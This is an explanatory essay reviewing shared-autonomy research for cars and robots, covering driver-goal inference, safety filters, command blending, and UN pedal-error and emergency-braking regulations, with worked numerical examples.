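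For unfamiliar tasks, the new assistant started with no skills, so people did the first attempt by hand. By the third attempt, everyone using it succeeded, compared with about 67 per cent with SAPS. Direct control had similar success rates and completion times throughout, but people spent less of that time at the joystick with the assistant, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives. One complaint about CASPER was that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

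### What would have to change at driving speed

Both remedies depend on the robot arm being able to stop and wait. If the assistant withdraws, the arm stops when the person lets go of the joystick, but a car travelling at 20 m/s keeps moving. An assistant that had been doing most of the steering would have to withdraw gradually and in a way the driver could feel. Otherwise, the driver might react too late, the same problem that makes traded control dangerous.

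It would also have to detect the problem sooner. Zurek and colleagues updated their estimates twice a second, and a car at 20 m/s travels ten metres between updates. A larger delay comes from averaging over the whole task, because a drive on a motorway has no obvious start. Suppose the driver has followed the lorry for 30 seconds, or 300 steps, with an excess cost of only 30. Confidence in following is $600/60=10$. The driver then heads for the hard shoulder, which adds 3 to the excess cost at every step. Confidence takes 135 more steps, or 13.5 seconds, to fall to 1, where the assistant gives up all its authority. Scoring only the last second or two of driving would avoid this delay but cause more false alarms.

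*CARPAL* (2020) describes a neural network that predicts the driver's possible paths and how useful those predictions would be for the car's decision. Judging confidence by how much the predictions help the decision is a sensible refinement, because confusing two goals does no harm if the assistant would do the same for both.

Language models are a problem because they respond slowly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose models drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at no more than 3.5 m/s. The car could keep moving while a model was generating a response. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the 127-metre course, taking 4 minutes and 44 seconds on its second attempt. Some failures occurred because a model acted on images that were already out of date.

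Smaller models built for driving are much faster. *GridDriver* (2026) describes one that runs on a single graphics card, plans a path in 33 milliseconds and takes 153 milliseconds on average to explain it in a sentence. At that speed, a car could run a language model several times a second, though this one only plans the car's path and doesn't infer what the driver wants.

Even that is too slow for processing the driver's inputs before they reach the wheels. In simulations described in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), automated cars completed at least 92 per cent of their routes with an added delay of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most 8 per cent with 200 milliseconds. A language model would have to propose goals in the background while a faster program compared them with the driver's inputs. This could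 work well for the hard shoulder, because the warning light comes on before the driver steers, so the model could add "stop on the hard shoulder" to its list of goals in time.

The learning would need the biggest change, because a driver with an overheating engine can't be expected to provide five demonstrations. The examples would have to come from recordings of other drivers, and the manufacturer could use those to add the goal before selling the car instead.

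### One assistant for two tasks

An assistant that only enforces constraints does not rely on a list of possible goals, so the driver's goal cannot be missing from one. Schaff and Walter tested whether this helps in practice. Their assistant makes the smallest corrections needed to keep a general reward above a minimum, and they never told it the pilot's task.

The first task was Lunar Lander, a two-dimensional game in which the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. The general reward included nothing about the flags. It penalised crashing, leaving the screen and, slightly, using fuel, and it favoured slow, upright flight to make learning easier. Schaff and Walter trained the assistant with imitations of novices trying to land.

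They then gave the same assistant to people with a different task, flying to a target floating at a random position. The target could be in a top corner of the screen, which called for manoeuvres that were not in the assistant's training. Sixteen people did both tasks, with the assistant and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. They flew 20 test runs in each condition.

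The assistant raised success rates and reduced crashes in both tasks. People using it landed successfully 90 per cent of the time on average. The improvement in success was statistically significant for each of the 16 people in both tasks, which is a much stronger result than a significant average. They also rated the assistant as more consistent than the placebo, although the placebo always did nothing.

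This is the best evidence in the experiments that an assistant can help with a goal its designers never gave it. But the two tasks are similar, since they use the same spacecraft and slow, upright flight works well for both. The assistant would probably have been less helpful to a pilot who wanted to fly a loop.

The results were more mixed when another 16 people flew a simulated drone with an assistant trained for that vehicle. Eleven of them crashed significantly less often, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Participants often remarked that the assistant steadied the drone by overriding their commands, which made them run out of time.

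### Fewer crashes and fewer arrivals

Schaff and Walter's simulated pilots also show the same problem, in an extreme form. The laggy and noisy pilots both fly well, but the laggy one repeats its previous action 80 per cent of the time and the noisy one acts at random half the time. The imitation pilot copies novices and flies very poorly. They trained a separate assistant with each kind of pilot and tested every pairing of pilot and assistant for 1,000 runs. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage that crashed.

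| Vehicle | Assistant trained with | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lander | No assistant | 38.9 / 56.7 | 19.9 / 79.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Lander | Laggy pilot | 55.2 / 39.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Lander | Noisy pilot | 82.8 / 7.3 | 86.6 / 3.6 | 14.7 / 48.1 |
| Lander | Imitation pilot | 62.4 / 29.3 | 60.2 / 16.1 | 0.3 / 1.5 |
| Drone | No assistant | 67.6 / 23.4 | 77.2 / 21.2 | 1.8 / 90.0 |
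| Drone | Laggy pilot | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 7.5 | 0.5 / 18.3 |
| Drone | Noisy pilot | 70.0 / 20.2 | 91.7 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 75.8 |
| Drone | Imitation pilot | 68.6 / 20.0 | 86.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

The drone assistant trained with the laggy pilot cut that pilot's crashes from 23 to 1 per cent, but also cut successes from 68 to 6 per cent. In the other 93 per cent of runs, the drone neither crashed nor reached the target. Schaff and Walter explain that the assistant stabilised the drone so strongly that the pilot could hardly move it.

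The assistant had trained with this pilot, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. The more likely reason is the assistant's objective, which limits the size of the corrections but doesn't measure whether the pilot gets anywhere. It therefore penalizes a moderate correction that always cancels forward motion no more than one of the same size that doesn't. A driver with such an assistant might avoid every collision but never reach the hard shoulder.

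### When the driver is unlike the ones in training

The table also shows how much a learned assistant depends on its training pilots. The imitation pilot crashed the lander in 99 per cent of runs with the assistant trained on the laggy pilot, and in 1.5 per cent with the assistant trained on imitations. But a pilot didn't always do best with the assistant trained on it. The laggy pilot landed far more often with the assistant trained on the noisy pilot, perhaps because random actions expose an assistant to more kinds of trouble. Training on a mixture of all three helped the laggy and noisy pilots slightly, but the imitation pilot crashed much more often.

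An assistant that never represents goals can still perform badly if an unmodelled goal leads the driver to do things that the training pilots never did. A safety filter with an exact safe set doesn't have this weakness.

Better simulations of human operators would help too. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar correcting assistant for a real robot arm. Their simulated operator finds human commands recorded in the situations closest to the current one, then replays a short stretch of one recording with small random changes. It needs less than five minutes of recordings.

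They compared this with an assistant trained on a neural-network imitation, as in Schaff and Walter's method. In simulation, both assistants made an expert operator worse at inserting a peg. The expert's progress score fell from 0.99 out of 1 without help to 0.93 with the new assistant and 0.44 with the other. The network had few recordings to learn from, so the gap might shrink with more. Sixteen people also used the new assistant on the real arm, where it generally improved success and saved time.

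To get these results, Sha and colleagues also rewarded their assistant for completing the particular task, which made it less independent of the goal. They assume that people behave the same way with help as without it. For a car, the recordings would need to include things drivers rarely do, such as stopping on the hard shoulder or reversing out of a blocked road.

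## Can a safety constraint be fully independent of the driver's goal?

A driver heading for the exit and a driver heading for the hard shoulder both want to avoid hitting a lorry, so an assistant could enforce a rule against collisions without knowing the driver's goal. The mathematics seems to support this, since the goal $g$ does not appear in the margin $m(x)$ that defines a safe set.

But a designer still has to choose that margin, decide which safe command the car should execute, and assume something about what other people will do. Each of these choices can favour some goals over others.

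### Deciding what counts as failure

A lane-keeping system treats leaving the lane as a failure. That usually suits drivers, but not when they cross the line to avoid a ladder in the road or mount the kerb to let an ambulance through. A minimum distance from obstacles has a similar weakness, since a driver who is parking may want to stop 30 centimetres from a wall.

In *Intention-Aware Supervisory Control with Driving Safety Applications* (2019), Sahin, Liu and colleagues described a safety filter, which they call a supervisor, for overtaking on a two-lane road. Their definition of safety requires the car to stay within the two lanes and keep its speed between 16 and 36 m/s. The car must also stay at least 10 metres ahead of or behind the other vehicle unless the car is in the left lane.

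With these limits, the driver behind the lorry could not stop on the hard shoulder, because it is outside the lanes and stopping means slowing below 16 m/s. They also could not follow the lorry for long. The lorry is travelling at 15 m/s, so a car doing at least 16 would close the gap from 50 metres to 10 within 40 seconds and then have to move left. The limits would in effect force this driver to overtake, even though they are defined without reference to a goal. They do no harm in the researchers' example, where the driver wants to overtake anyway.

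The racing filter by Oh and colleagues treats leaving the track as a failure. They describe the conditions under which a filter has to keep a vehicle safe as a "social contract" between its operator, the public and policymakers. That seems right, because the limits people will accept depend on what they use the vehicle for. A rule against driving on grass, for example, would bother few people on a racetrack but many on a farm.

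Regulators face the same problem. UN Regulation 131 (as published on EUR-Lex) requires emergency braking systems on heavy vehicles to take "no action in normal driving situations", so someone has to define normal driving.

### Choosing among safe commands

Once the designer has defined failure, a minimal-intervention filter executes the safe command closest to the driver's. To measure closeness, it needs some way to compare a change of speed with a change of direction. Let $\Delta a$ be the change in acceleration in m/s², $\Delta v_y$ the change in sideways speed in m/s, and $w$ the weight on moving sideways. The filter could then minimise

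$$(\Delta a)^2+w\,(\Delta v_y)^2$$

Suppose the driver is getting too close to the lorry, and the car can stay safe either by braking at 3 m/s² or by moving left at 1.2 m/s. Braking scores 9 and moving left scores $1.44w$. The filter picks the lower score, so it moves the car into the overtaking lane if the designer sets $w$ below 6.25, and brakes to keep it behind the lorry if $w$ is higher.

Sahin and colleagues found that the safe commands can form a non-convex set, so a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. They suggest correcting the controls in an order that the user chooses, such as speed before steering, because drivers may find a change of speed less invasive. The chosen order can reflect a driver's general preference, but not what they want at a particular moment.

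The need to choose is clearer when an obstacle is straight ahead and the car could pass it on either side. A filter that stays close to the driver's command will pick the side the driver is already steering towards. This is a crude form of goal inference, because it uses the steering angle as evidence of where the driver wants to go. Anderson's corridor planner doesn't use this evidence. A driver who hasn't noticed the obstacle probably has no preference, in which case either side will do.

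### What other drivers might do

Whether a command is safe depends on how other road users are assumed to behave. Suppose the car passes the 16-metre lorry at a relative speed of 5 m/s, with a barrier on its left. They are alongside each other for about four seconds. If the lorry could drift across the gap between them in one second, the car would have no sure escape, and a filter that assumed this worst case would have to forbid overtaking.

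That is why Oh and colleagues trained their racing filter against the game's ordinary opponents, with aggression set to 30 per cent, rather than hostile ones. In effect, they used the driver's goal to decide how much danger to guard against. A driver content to follow would have lost little under the more cautious assumption that opponents were hostile.

Sahin and colleagues' supervisor starts with a conservative assumption about the vehicle ahead and relaxes it as evidence arrives. It models that vehicle's driver as either cautious or aggressive. A cautious driver tends to keep to their own speed, while an aggressive driver matches the speed of any car within 60 metres, which makes overtaking harder. Until the supervisor has identified the type of driver, it allows for the vehicle ahead jumping to any speed between 0 and 33.5 m/s in a tenth of a second.

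A computer works out the safe sets in advance. It starts with the left lane, $C_0$, where the car is always safe because the other vehicle in this model never changes lanes. It then repeatedly applies

$$C_{i+1}=\text{Pre}(C_i)\cap Q_{\text{safe}}$$

$Q_{\text{safe}}$ contains the states that meet the definition of safety, and $\text{Pre}(C_i)$ contains the states from which some command will bring the car into $C_i$ at the next step, whatever the other vehicle does. For the cautious default, the set stopped growing after 12 rounds. The computer then starts from this set to compute one for each known kind of driver, so each of those sets contains the default set and possibly more states.

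On the road, the supervisor keeps checking whether the other vehicle's recent movements are possible under each model. When it rules one out, it switches to the safe set for the other. The switch cannot put the car outside the safe set, because every state in the default set is also in the new one.

Sahin and colleagues tested this in simulations and compared the supervisor's limits with a person's recorded driving in a simulator. Identifying the other driver's intention considerably reduced how often the supervisor would have needed to override the person. They don't report a study with a group of participants, so it's unclear how much ordinary drivers would benefit.

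The guarantee also requires the other driver to match one of the two models and not to change. As written, the rule never updates a driver's classification, so someone who seemed cautious at first and then sped up to block an overtaking car would still be classified as cautious. The supervisor doesn't need to infer the goal of the driver it assists, but its guarantee can fail if the driver ahead changes goals or has one that neither model covers.

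### Whether the driver is about to slow down anyway

An assistant that intervenes early also has to predict its own driver. Someone approaching a parked car at speed may be about to brake, in which case taking over would be a false alarm. *CARPAL* describes a system that predicts the driver's path over the next three seconds and compares it with a backup plan. It gives each position $s$ on a path the score

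$$r(s)=\text{sigmoid}(d^2)+0.1\log P(s\mid I)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $P(s\mid I)$ is how likely the driver is to pass through $s$, given their predicted intention $I$. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 at the obstacle towards 1 further away. It reaches 0.98 at two metres, so distance beyond that makes almost no difference.

A neural network estimates the average score of the driver's possible paths and of the backup plans, and how much each score varies. If the backup plans score better and both estimates are fairly certain, the car takes over. If the backup plans score better but either estimate is uncertain, the car only warns the driver. Otherwise it does nothing.

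This confidence is about the score, not the path, so the car can intervene even when the predicted paths differ by several metres but all pass too close to a parked car.

The researchers trained and tested the system on recordings from 30 hours of city driving. The recordings, made with a safety driver, contained no dangerous incidents, so the researchers created some by stretching the recorded paths by 20 per cent or adding obstacles to the camera images. The system detected more dangerous cases than a rule based on path accuracy. A simpler predictor, which assumed that the car would hold its speed, raised more false alarms for the same detection rate because it could not predict the driver slowing down. The tests were offline, so nobody experienced an intervention.

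The score also makes safety depend on the driver's goal. If the driver is about 150 times less likely to pass through one position than another, the second term differs by 0.5 between them, the most the safety term can vary. A safe path that is very unlike what the driver seems to want can therefore score worse than a dangerous one.

### Steering and accelerating to show you mean it

Production cars deal with unusual goals more simply, by treating certain actions as signs that the driver is acting deliberately. For example, a lane-keeping system may stop resisting when the driver uses the turn signal. Under UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, a driver can cancel the braking at any time with a "conscious action". The rule's examples are "a steering action or an accelerator kick-down" (pressing the accelerator all the way down). Regulation 131 uses the same words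 for heavy vehicles, and so does India's new standard, ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026).

These provisions let the driver override the constraint without explaining why. If a driver accelerates hard to get clear of a junction, the car can allow it without a model of that goal. But the car can only detect the action, so it may treat a frightened driver's wrench of the wheel as a deliberate override.

Cars also differ in how they respond to gentle steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping with the steering while the driver moves to one side of the lane. The versions of General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot that IIHS studied stop centring the car when the driver does this. The Tesla driver then has to switch the system back on, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the driver returns to the middle of the lane and stops steering.

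To find out whether this matters, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of these four makes for *Design intent gets lost in translation*. They showed the owners videos of a car passing a pickup with a trailer whose tyres were touching the lane line. Many drivers would want to move over a little there while staying in the lane.

Owners of systems that allow steering were 26 per cent more likely to say they would move to one side, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). They were 40 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48 per cent less likely if the pickup had been weaving. Mueller suggests drivers may be reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards.

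Each group included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the owners chose their own cars, and they reported what they would do rather than being observed driving. Most owners in every group also believed that their system tolerated steering, even when it did not. If the design affects behaviour, it seems to do so more through habit than through understanding.

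### A full press of the accelerator towards a wall

A driver who stops a metre from a wall and then floors the accelerator has probably mistaken it for the brake. Yet under Regulation 152, flooring the accelerator can show that the driver is acting deliberately. The car therefore has to interpret the same pedal input as a mistake or as deliberate, depending on the situation.

UN Regulation 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error", came into force in June 2025, according to the United Nations treaty record. Japan proposed developing it. Older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*.

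The regulation doesn't require the car to work out what the driver was thinking. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the test. The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from a vehicle, a wall or a pedestrian, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with nothing in the way.

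A car that normally accelerates at 4 m/s² would hit a wall one metre away at about 10.2 km/h, so the system has to cut the impact speed by 30 per cent, to 7.1 km/h. From 1.5 metres away, the car would hit the wall at 12.5 km/h. A 30 per cent cut would leave 8.7 km/h, so the 8 km/h limit applies instead.

A newer version of the rule adds a test in which the car creeps forward with the engine idling. In that test, the system must prevent a collision or suppress the acceleration by the moment of impact. Japan will apply this version to new models from September 2030.

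The tests use a full press of the accelerator, so they do not require a car to resist someone who edges towards a wall to park. The rule also allows an off switch, provided the car shows the driver that the system is off. The few drivers who have a good reason to floor the accelerator close to an obstacle, such as to push a stranded car out of the road, would have to switch the system off first.

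The rule works because hardly anyone has such a goal. Suppose a driver presses the wrong pedal once in every 100,000 starts, and always presses it fully. If drivers at green lights deliberately floor the accelerator once in 100 starts, only about 1 in 1,000 full presses is a mistake. If drivers facing a wall deliberately floor it once in a million starts, about 10 in 11 full presses are mistakes. Regulators in effect made this inference in advance, from the situation, so the car doesn't have to make it for each driver.

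Crash researchers have the same difficulty in telling mistakes from choices. *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders* found signs of pedal errors in 4.6 per cent of crashes, after weighting, using data that cars had stored just before crashing. But the researchers assumed that crashes from a full stop were not pedal errors, because drivers often have good reason to accelerate hard when setting off. That may have excluded many real mistakes, since TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study* reports that about 49 per cent of pedal errors in British crash records happened at the vehicle's initial start-up.

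The speed of the driver's foot might be a better clue. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* describes a simulator study of how quickly and forcefully people press each pedal in normal driving. If they press the two pedals differently enough, a car could recognise a braking movement on the accelerator. The paper emphasises avoiding false activations.

Regulation 175 avoids most false activations by covering very few situations, so it may miss most real errors. Transport Canada (2026) examined data from 14 pedal-error crashes and found that the rule would not have required the system to intervene in any of them. According to an earlier UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rule would have required intervention in "only a few". Fourteen crashes are too few to establish a national rate, but both accounts suggest that the test is too narrow.

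Transport Canada's proposed research would cover obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, different ways of pressing the pedal, and tests for false positives. Extending the rule would catch more mistakes, but also more drivers who meant to accelerate, such as someone who stops behind a parked van and then pulls out quickly into a gap in traffic.

### Why a narrow rule depends on fewer goals

These difficulties don't make every constraint equally dependent on the driver's goal. If one definition of failure includes everything that a narrower one does, any path that avoids failure under the broader definition also avoids it under the narrower one. Narrowing the definition can therefore let the driver achieve more goals, but never fewer.

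| The car must | Drivers it could hinder |
|---|---|
| Not hit a person | Almost none |
| Not hit anything solid | Someone pushing a stranded car |
| Stay 1.6 metres from any obstacle | Also someone parking, or squeezing past parked cars |
| Stay in its lane | Someone avoiding debris, giving way to an ambulance or stopping on the hard shoulder |
| Stay in its lane and above 16 m/s | Also someone following a lorry at 15 m/s |

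*CARPAL* defines a near collision as coming within 1.6 metres. That distance is reasonable at speed but far too large for a car park.

A broader rule prevents more kinds of harm but doesn't necessarily prevent more crashes. Automatic braking has roughly halved the rear-end crashes it targets, while lane systems have had a much smaller effect on cars leaving the road.

Even with the narrowest rule, the designer must choose between safe corrections. If the lorry brakes suddenly while the left lane is clear, a filter that only prevents collisions could slow the car or move it left. When there is room for either, slowing down is usually the better default, because the driver can still follow the lorry, take the exit or overtake later, whereas moving left may mean missing the exit. To choose this default, the designer needs a rough idea of what drivers on that road might want, although the filter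 doesn't need to infer what a particular driver wants.

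## Can one vehicle infer goals and enforce constraints together?

A safety filter doesn't help the driver find a gap, and an assistant that infers goals may help the driver toward the wrong one. Blending the assistant's command with the driver's is the easiest way to add its help, but it can cause a crash even when each command is safe on its own.

### How two safe commands average into a crash

The roboticist Peter Trautman raised this objection to blending in 2015. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the car has to move at least 2 metres to either side to clear it. The driver steers to pass 2.5 metres to the left, and the assistant steers to pass 2.5 metres to the right. Counting left as positive, the blended command moves the car sideways by

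$$y=2.5(1-\lambda)-2.5\lambda=2.5-5\lambda$$

The car hits the obstacle at every $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.9, because the obstacle splits the safe commands into two separate ranges.

Arbitration can reduce the problem. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) lower a robot's authority as its target diverges from the user's. But in the example, $\lambda$ would have to fall below 0.1, so they also put a safety filter after the blending.

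### Filtering the help

In a car, this design would first blend the commands and then find the closest safe one:

$$u_0=(1-\lambda)u_d+\lambda u_a(b),\qquad u=\arg\min_{u}\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to }\ Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x)$$

The assistant's command $u_a$ depends on its belief $b$ about the driver's goal, but the constraint does not. A wrong belief can therefore waste the driver's time and effort, but it can't take the car out of the safe set as long as the set is correct and the car starts inside it.

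The filter makes the blended command safe, but not necessarily sensible. With $\lambda=0.6$, the blend would move the car half a metre to the right, so the nearest safe command passes the obstacle on the right, even though the driver steered left. It would be better to choose the side the driver steered toward first, and then blend only commands that pass on that side.

Guler and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated robot arm and compared it with a version that only penalized getting close to obstacles. In a shelf with narrow openings, the arm made an average of 44 contacts per run with no obstacle avoidance, 19 with the penalty and 17 with the filter. Among moving obstacles, the averages were 13, 1.6 and 2.1. The filter mainly made contacts shorter and shallower. Contacts still occurred, partly because the software enforced the constraint only approximately at each step. The filter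 also made the arm's movements jerkier.

Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to pick cubes out of clutter. Goal-directed help without the filter tended to increase collisions, and adding the filter reduced them. But people had the fewest collisions with the filter alone. They most liked having both the help and the filter, or neither. The study was too small to establish these differences, but it gives no sign that goal-directed help made people safer.

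The benefit of this design also depends on keeping the belief about the driver's goal out of the safety constraint. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer system that infers which region a person wants a robot arm to reach, then treats all other regions as forbidden. If the inference is wrong, the robot must avoid the person's real target. A car built this way could infer that the driver wants the exit and then block the overtaking lane as if it were dangerous.

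### Three drivers behind the lorry

Suppose the assistant correctly infers that the driver wants to overtake, and plans to accelerate at 2 m/s² from 20 to 25 m/s to match the traffic in the left lane. If the car does this before changing lanes, it reaches 25 m/s after 2.5 seconds, 31 metres behind the lorry. At that speed, a filter that allows for the lorry braking at 8 m/s² requires a gap of 25 metres, up from 11 metres at 20 m/s. The car is closing on the lorry at 10 m/s, so it has about 0.6 seconds to leave the lane before a last-resort filter brakes. A gentler filter with $\gamma=0.9$, acting every 0.1 seconds, would start to limit the acceleration about 1.9 seconds after it begins.

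The assistant inferred the driver's goal correctly, but the filter still blocked its help. An assistant that accounted for the filter's limits could move into the left lane before accelerating, though it would need a longer gap there.

If the assistant wrongly infers that this driver wants the exit, it might hold the car in the right-hand lane and slow it at 1 m/s². The filter allows this because the car stays clear of the lorry. After five seconds the car is down to 15 m/s, and the gap in the left lane may have closed before the driver could use it. The mistake is safe only if the safe set also accounts for traffic behind, since needless slowing can cause a crash too.

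If the driver heads for the hard shoulder because the engine is overheating, and the shoulder isn't in the goal set, the assistant may again steer the car back into its lane. The filter doesn't correct this, because its safety margin doesn't account for an overheating engine. The combination works much better if the assistant returns control when no known goal fits, because the filter can keep protecting the driver after the assistant stops helping.

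### Rewarding safety and progress together

A designer can instead put safety and the inferred goal into one objective, as Dream2Assist does with its combined reward. The assistant can then trade safety against the goal. If overtaking earns a reward of 10 and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, the assistant will overtake whenever the risk of a collision is below 1 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100,000 lowers that limit to 0.01 per cent, but not to zero. If the inferred goal is wrong, the assistant takes the risk for something the driver doesn't want.

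A combined objective has the advantage of looking ahead, whereas a filter that makes the smallest correction at each moment may need bigger ones later. Suppose the car has to slow from 20 to 15 m/s behind the lorry, and we measure the total intervention by squaring the correction ten times a second and adding the results. Braking at 8 m/s² at the last moment gives a total of 400, compared with 50 for braking at 1 m/s² for five seconds.

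Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, give a filter this kind of foresight without letting it trade away safety. A neural network $W(x)$ estimates the total correction still to come from state $x$. For each safe command, the filter calculates

$$r=\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+W(x')-W(x)$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the original command and $x'$ is the next state. If $W$ is accurate, $r$ is the extra correction that the command will cause compared with the best possible plan. The filter stays close to the original command but penalises values of $r$ above a set tolerance. The safety constraint remains absolute, so errors in $W$ can lead to unnecessary corrections but not to unsafe ones.

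In simulations of a drone avoiding two obstacles from 100 new starting positions, this method roughly halved the total intervention compared with an ordinary filter. But no person was flying the drone, and the method assumes a fixed controller whose future commands depend only on the state. A driver's commands also depend on their goal. For example, braking gently for five seconds makes sense if the driver would otherwise stay behind the lorry, but is unnecessary if they were about to overtake. A car could therefore use goal inference to decide how early the filter should act, while keeping the definition of safety independent of the goal.

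### The closest command that is good enough

Reddy and colleagues let the assistant choose the command closest to the user's among those that score well enough. It learns the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in state $s$, subtracts the value of the worst action to get $Q'$, and accepts any action for which

$$Q'(s,a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action. With $\alpha=0$ the assistant always takes the best action, and with $\alpha=1$ it accepts everything the user does.

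Twelve people played Lunar Lander with $\alpha=0.6$. Each landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the assistant than alone. With its help, they also landed more often than the assistant did by itself, but crashed more often. The assistant wasn't given the location of the landing site, so it had to use the players' commands to get there, but following them made it less safe.

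The values combine general rewards, such as for flying slowly and upright, with feedback on whether the user succeeded, so progress can compensate for danger, as in any combined objective. The threshold also depends on the values of the other available actions, which could be a serious problem in a car. Suppose braking behind the lorry has a value of 10, running into it has a value of −90, and swerving into a car alongside has a value of −500. Subtracting the worst value gives 510, 410 and 0. With $\alpha=0.6$ the threshold is 204, so the assistant would let the driver hit the lorry. Without the car alongside, the values after subtraction would be 100 and 0, and the assistant would brake.

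Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, reverse Schaff and Walter's method by maximising the reward while limiting the number of interventions. One version gives the assistant a fixed budget of interventions, and once that runs out, only the user's actions take effect. With a budget of 50 and ten decisions a second, a car's assistant could use up its interventions in five seconds of matching speed to a gap, then be unable to intervene when the lorry braked.

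Another version penalizes each intervention. With simulated players, it generally earned the most reward for a given amount of intervention, and it came close to the best possible score in a Super Mario game while intervening 21 per cent of the time. A third version automatically adjusts the penalty to aim for a chosen intervention rate, but it often exceeded that rate. Tan and colleagues did not test any version with people in a controlled study.

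Broad and colleagues' controller also executes the acceptable command closest to the user's, but it accepts commands based only on predicted safety. Twenty people drove a simulated race car and a two-wheeled balancing robot wherever they liked. With the controller, they stayed safe in significantly more runs and for significantly longer. Some deliberately drove at the edge of safety to see what the controller would do, which suggests that drivers may take more risks once they know such a controller is there.

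The designs differ in what they need to know about the task:

| Design | What the designer must supply | Can progress outweigh safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Help followed by a filter | Goals for the help; a model of the vehicle and a definition of failure for the filter | Not if the safe set is right |
| Dream2Assist's combined reward | Goals, with examples and a reward for each | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, most informed version | Possible goals and a model of how users pursue each | Yes |
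| Reddy and colleagues, intermediate version | Possible goals and recordings of users pursuing them | Yes |
| Reddy and colleagues, most general version | General rewards and feedback on success | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | A task reward and a limit or penalty for interventions | Yes |
| Broad and colleagues | A model or recordings of the vehicle's motion, and a definition of unsafe states | Not if the predictions are right |

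### What the vehicle tests add

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of filter in a full-size car, on commands from either a professional driver told to leave the track or an automated racing controller. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the boundaries in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s with the professional driver. Such a filter could plausibly also check a blend of a driver's and an assistant's commands, though the researchers did not test this.

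The filter changed the professional driver's commands 84 per cent of the time. Near the edge of the safe set, it often steered opposite to the driver. That is reasonable when someone is trying to leave the track, but it may leave a driver with little control there. The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* also kept a real car on an oval track, by slowing it before a bend. In a simulation of the same stretch, the driver's inputs alone took the car off the track.

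Some vehicle systems already combine goals with safety checks, but in a different order. Wang and colleagues' assistant checks a lane change for safety before it blends its steering with the driver's, so the driver's input could still take the car off the safe path. In Nguyen and colleagues' SAFe-Copilot, a vision-language model infers the driver's intention and also decides whose plan to follow, so a misunderstanding can affect both decisions. A separate filter after that choice could catch some of the resulting errors.

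Wu and colleagues describe an earlier lane-changing controller that pursues a goal and enforces safety constraints in a single calculation. It uses a barrier function for safety and a Lyapunov function for progress, which measures the car's distance from its target state and should keep falling. In the usual form of this method, the controller can relax the progress requirement but not the safety requirement. This avoids the trade-off in a combined reward, but the controller still needs the driver's intended lane as an input.

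### When the driver cannot tell which part is acting

When a driver feels the wheel resist, the system may have inferred the wrong goal, or its safety filter may have detected a car alongside. Pushing harder is sensible if the goal is wrong, but dangerous if there is a car alongside. In the robot-arm study from *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, users complained that one goal-directed assistant "often resisted their inputs". Drivers who get used to overpowering such an assistant might do the same to the filter, particularly since UN rules let them cancel emergency braking by steering.

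*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* describes a robot arm that communicates through resistance. When its confidence about the goal is low, it only makes movement away from the likely goal feel heavier. When its confidence is high, it pulls towards the goal. A separate force steers people away from arm positions where control becomes unreliable. User studies found better performance and more agreement between person and robot. But the arm can add the two forces, so a user may be unable to tell them apart. To keep them distinct, a car could use a steady pull for help with a goal and a vibration for danger.

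The filter can also mislead the assistant. If it stops a driver from moving left, an assistant that relies on the car's path may infer that the driver wants to follow the lorry, because the car stayed in its lane. Using the driver's original inputs instead avoids this, but the driver may give up steering left, which leaves less evidence of wanting to overtake.

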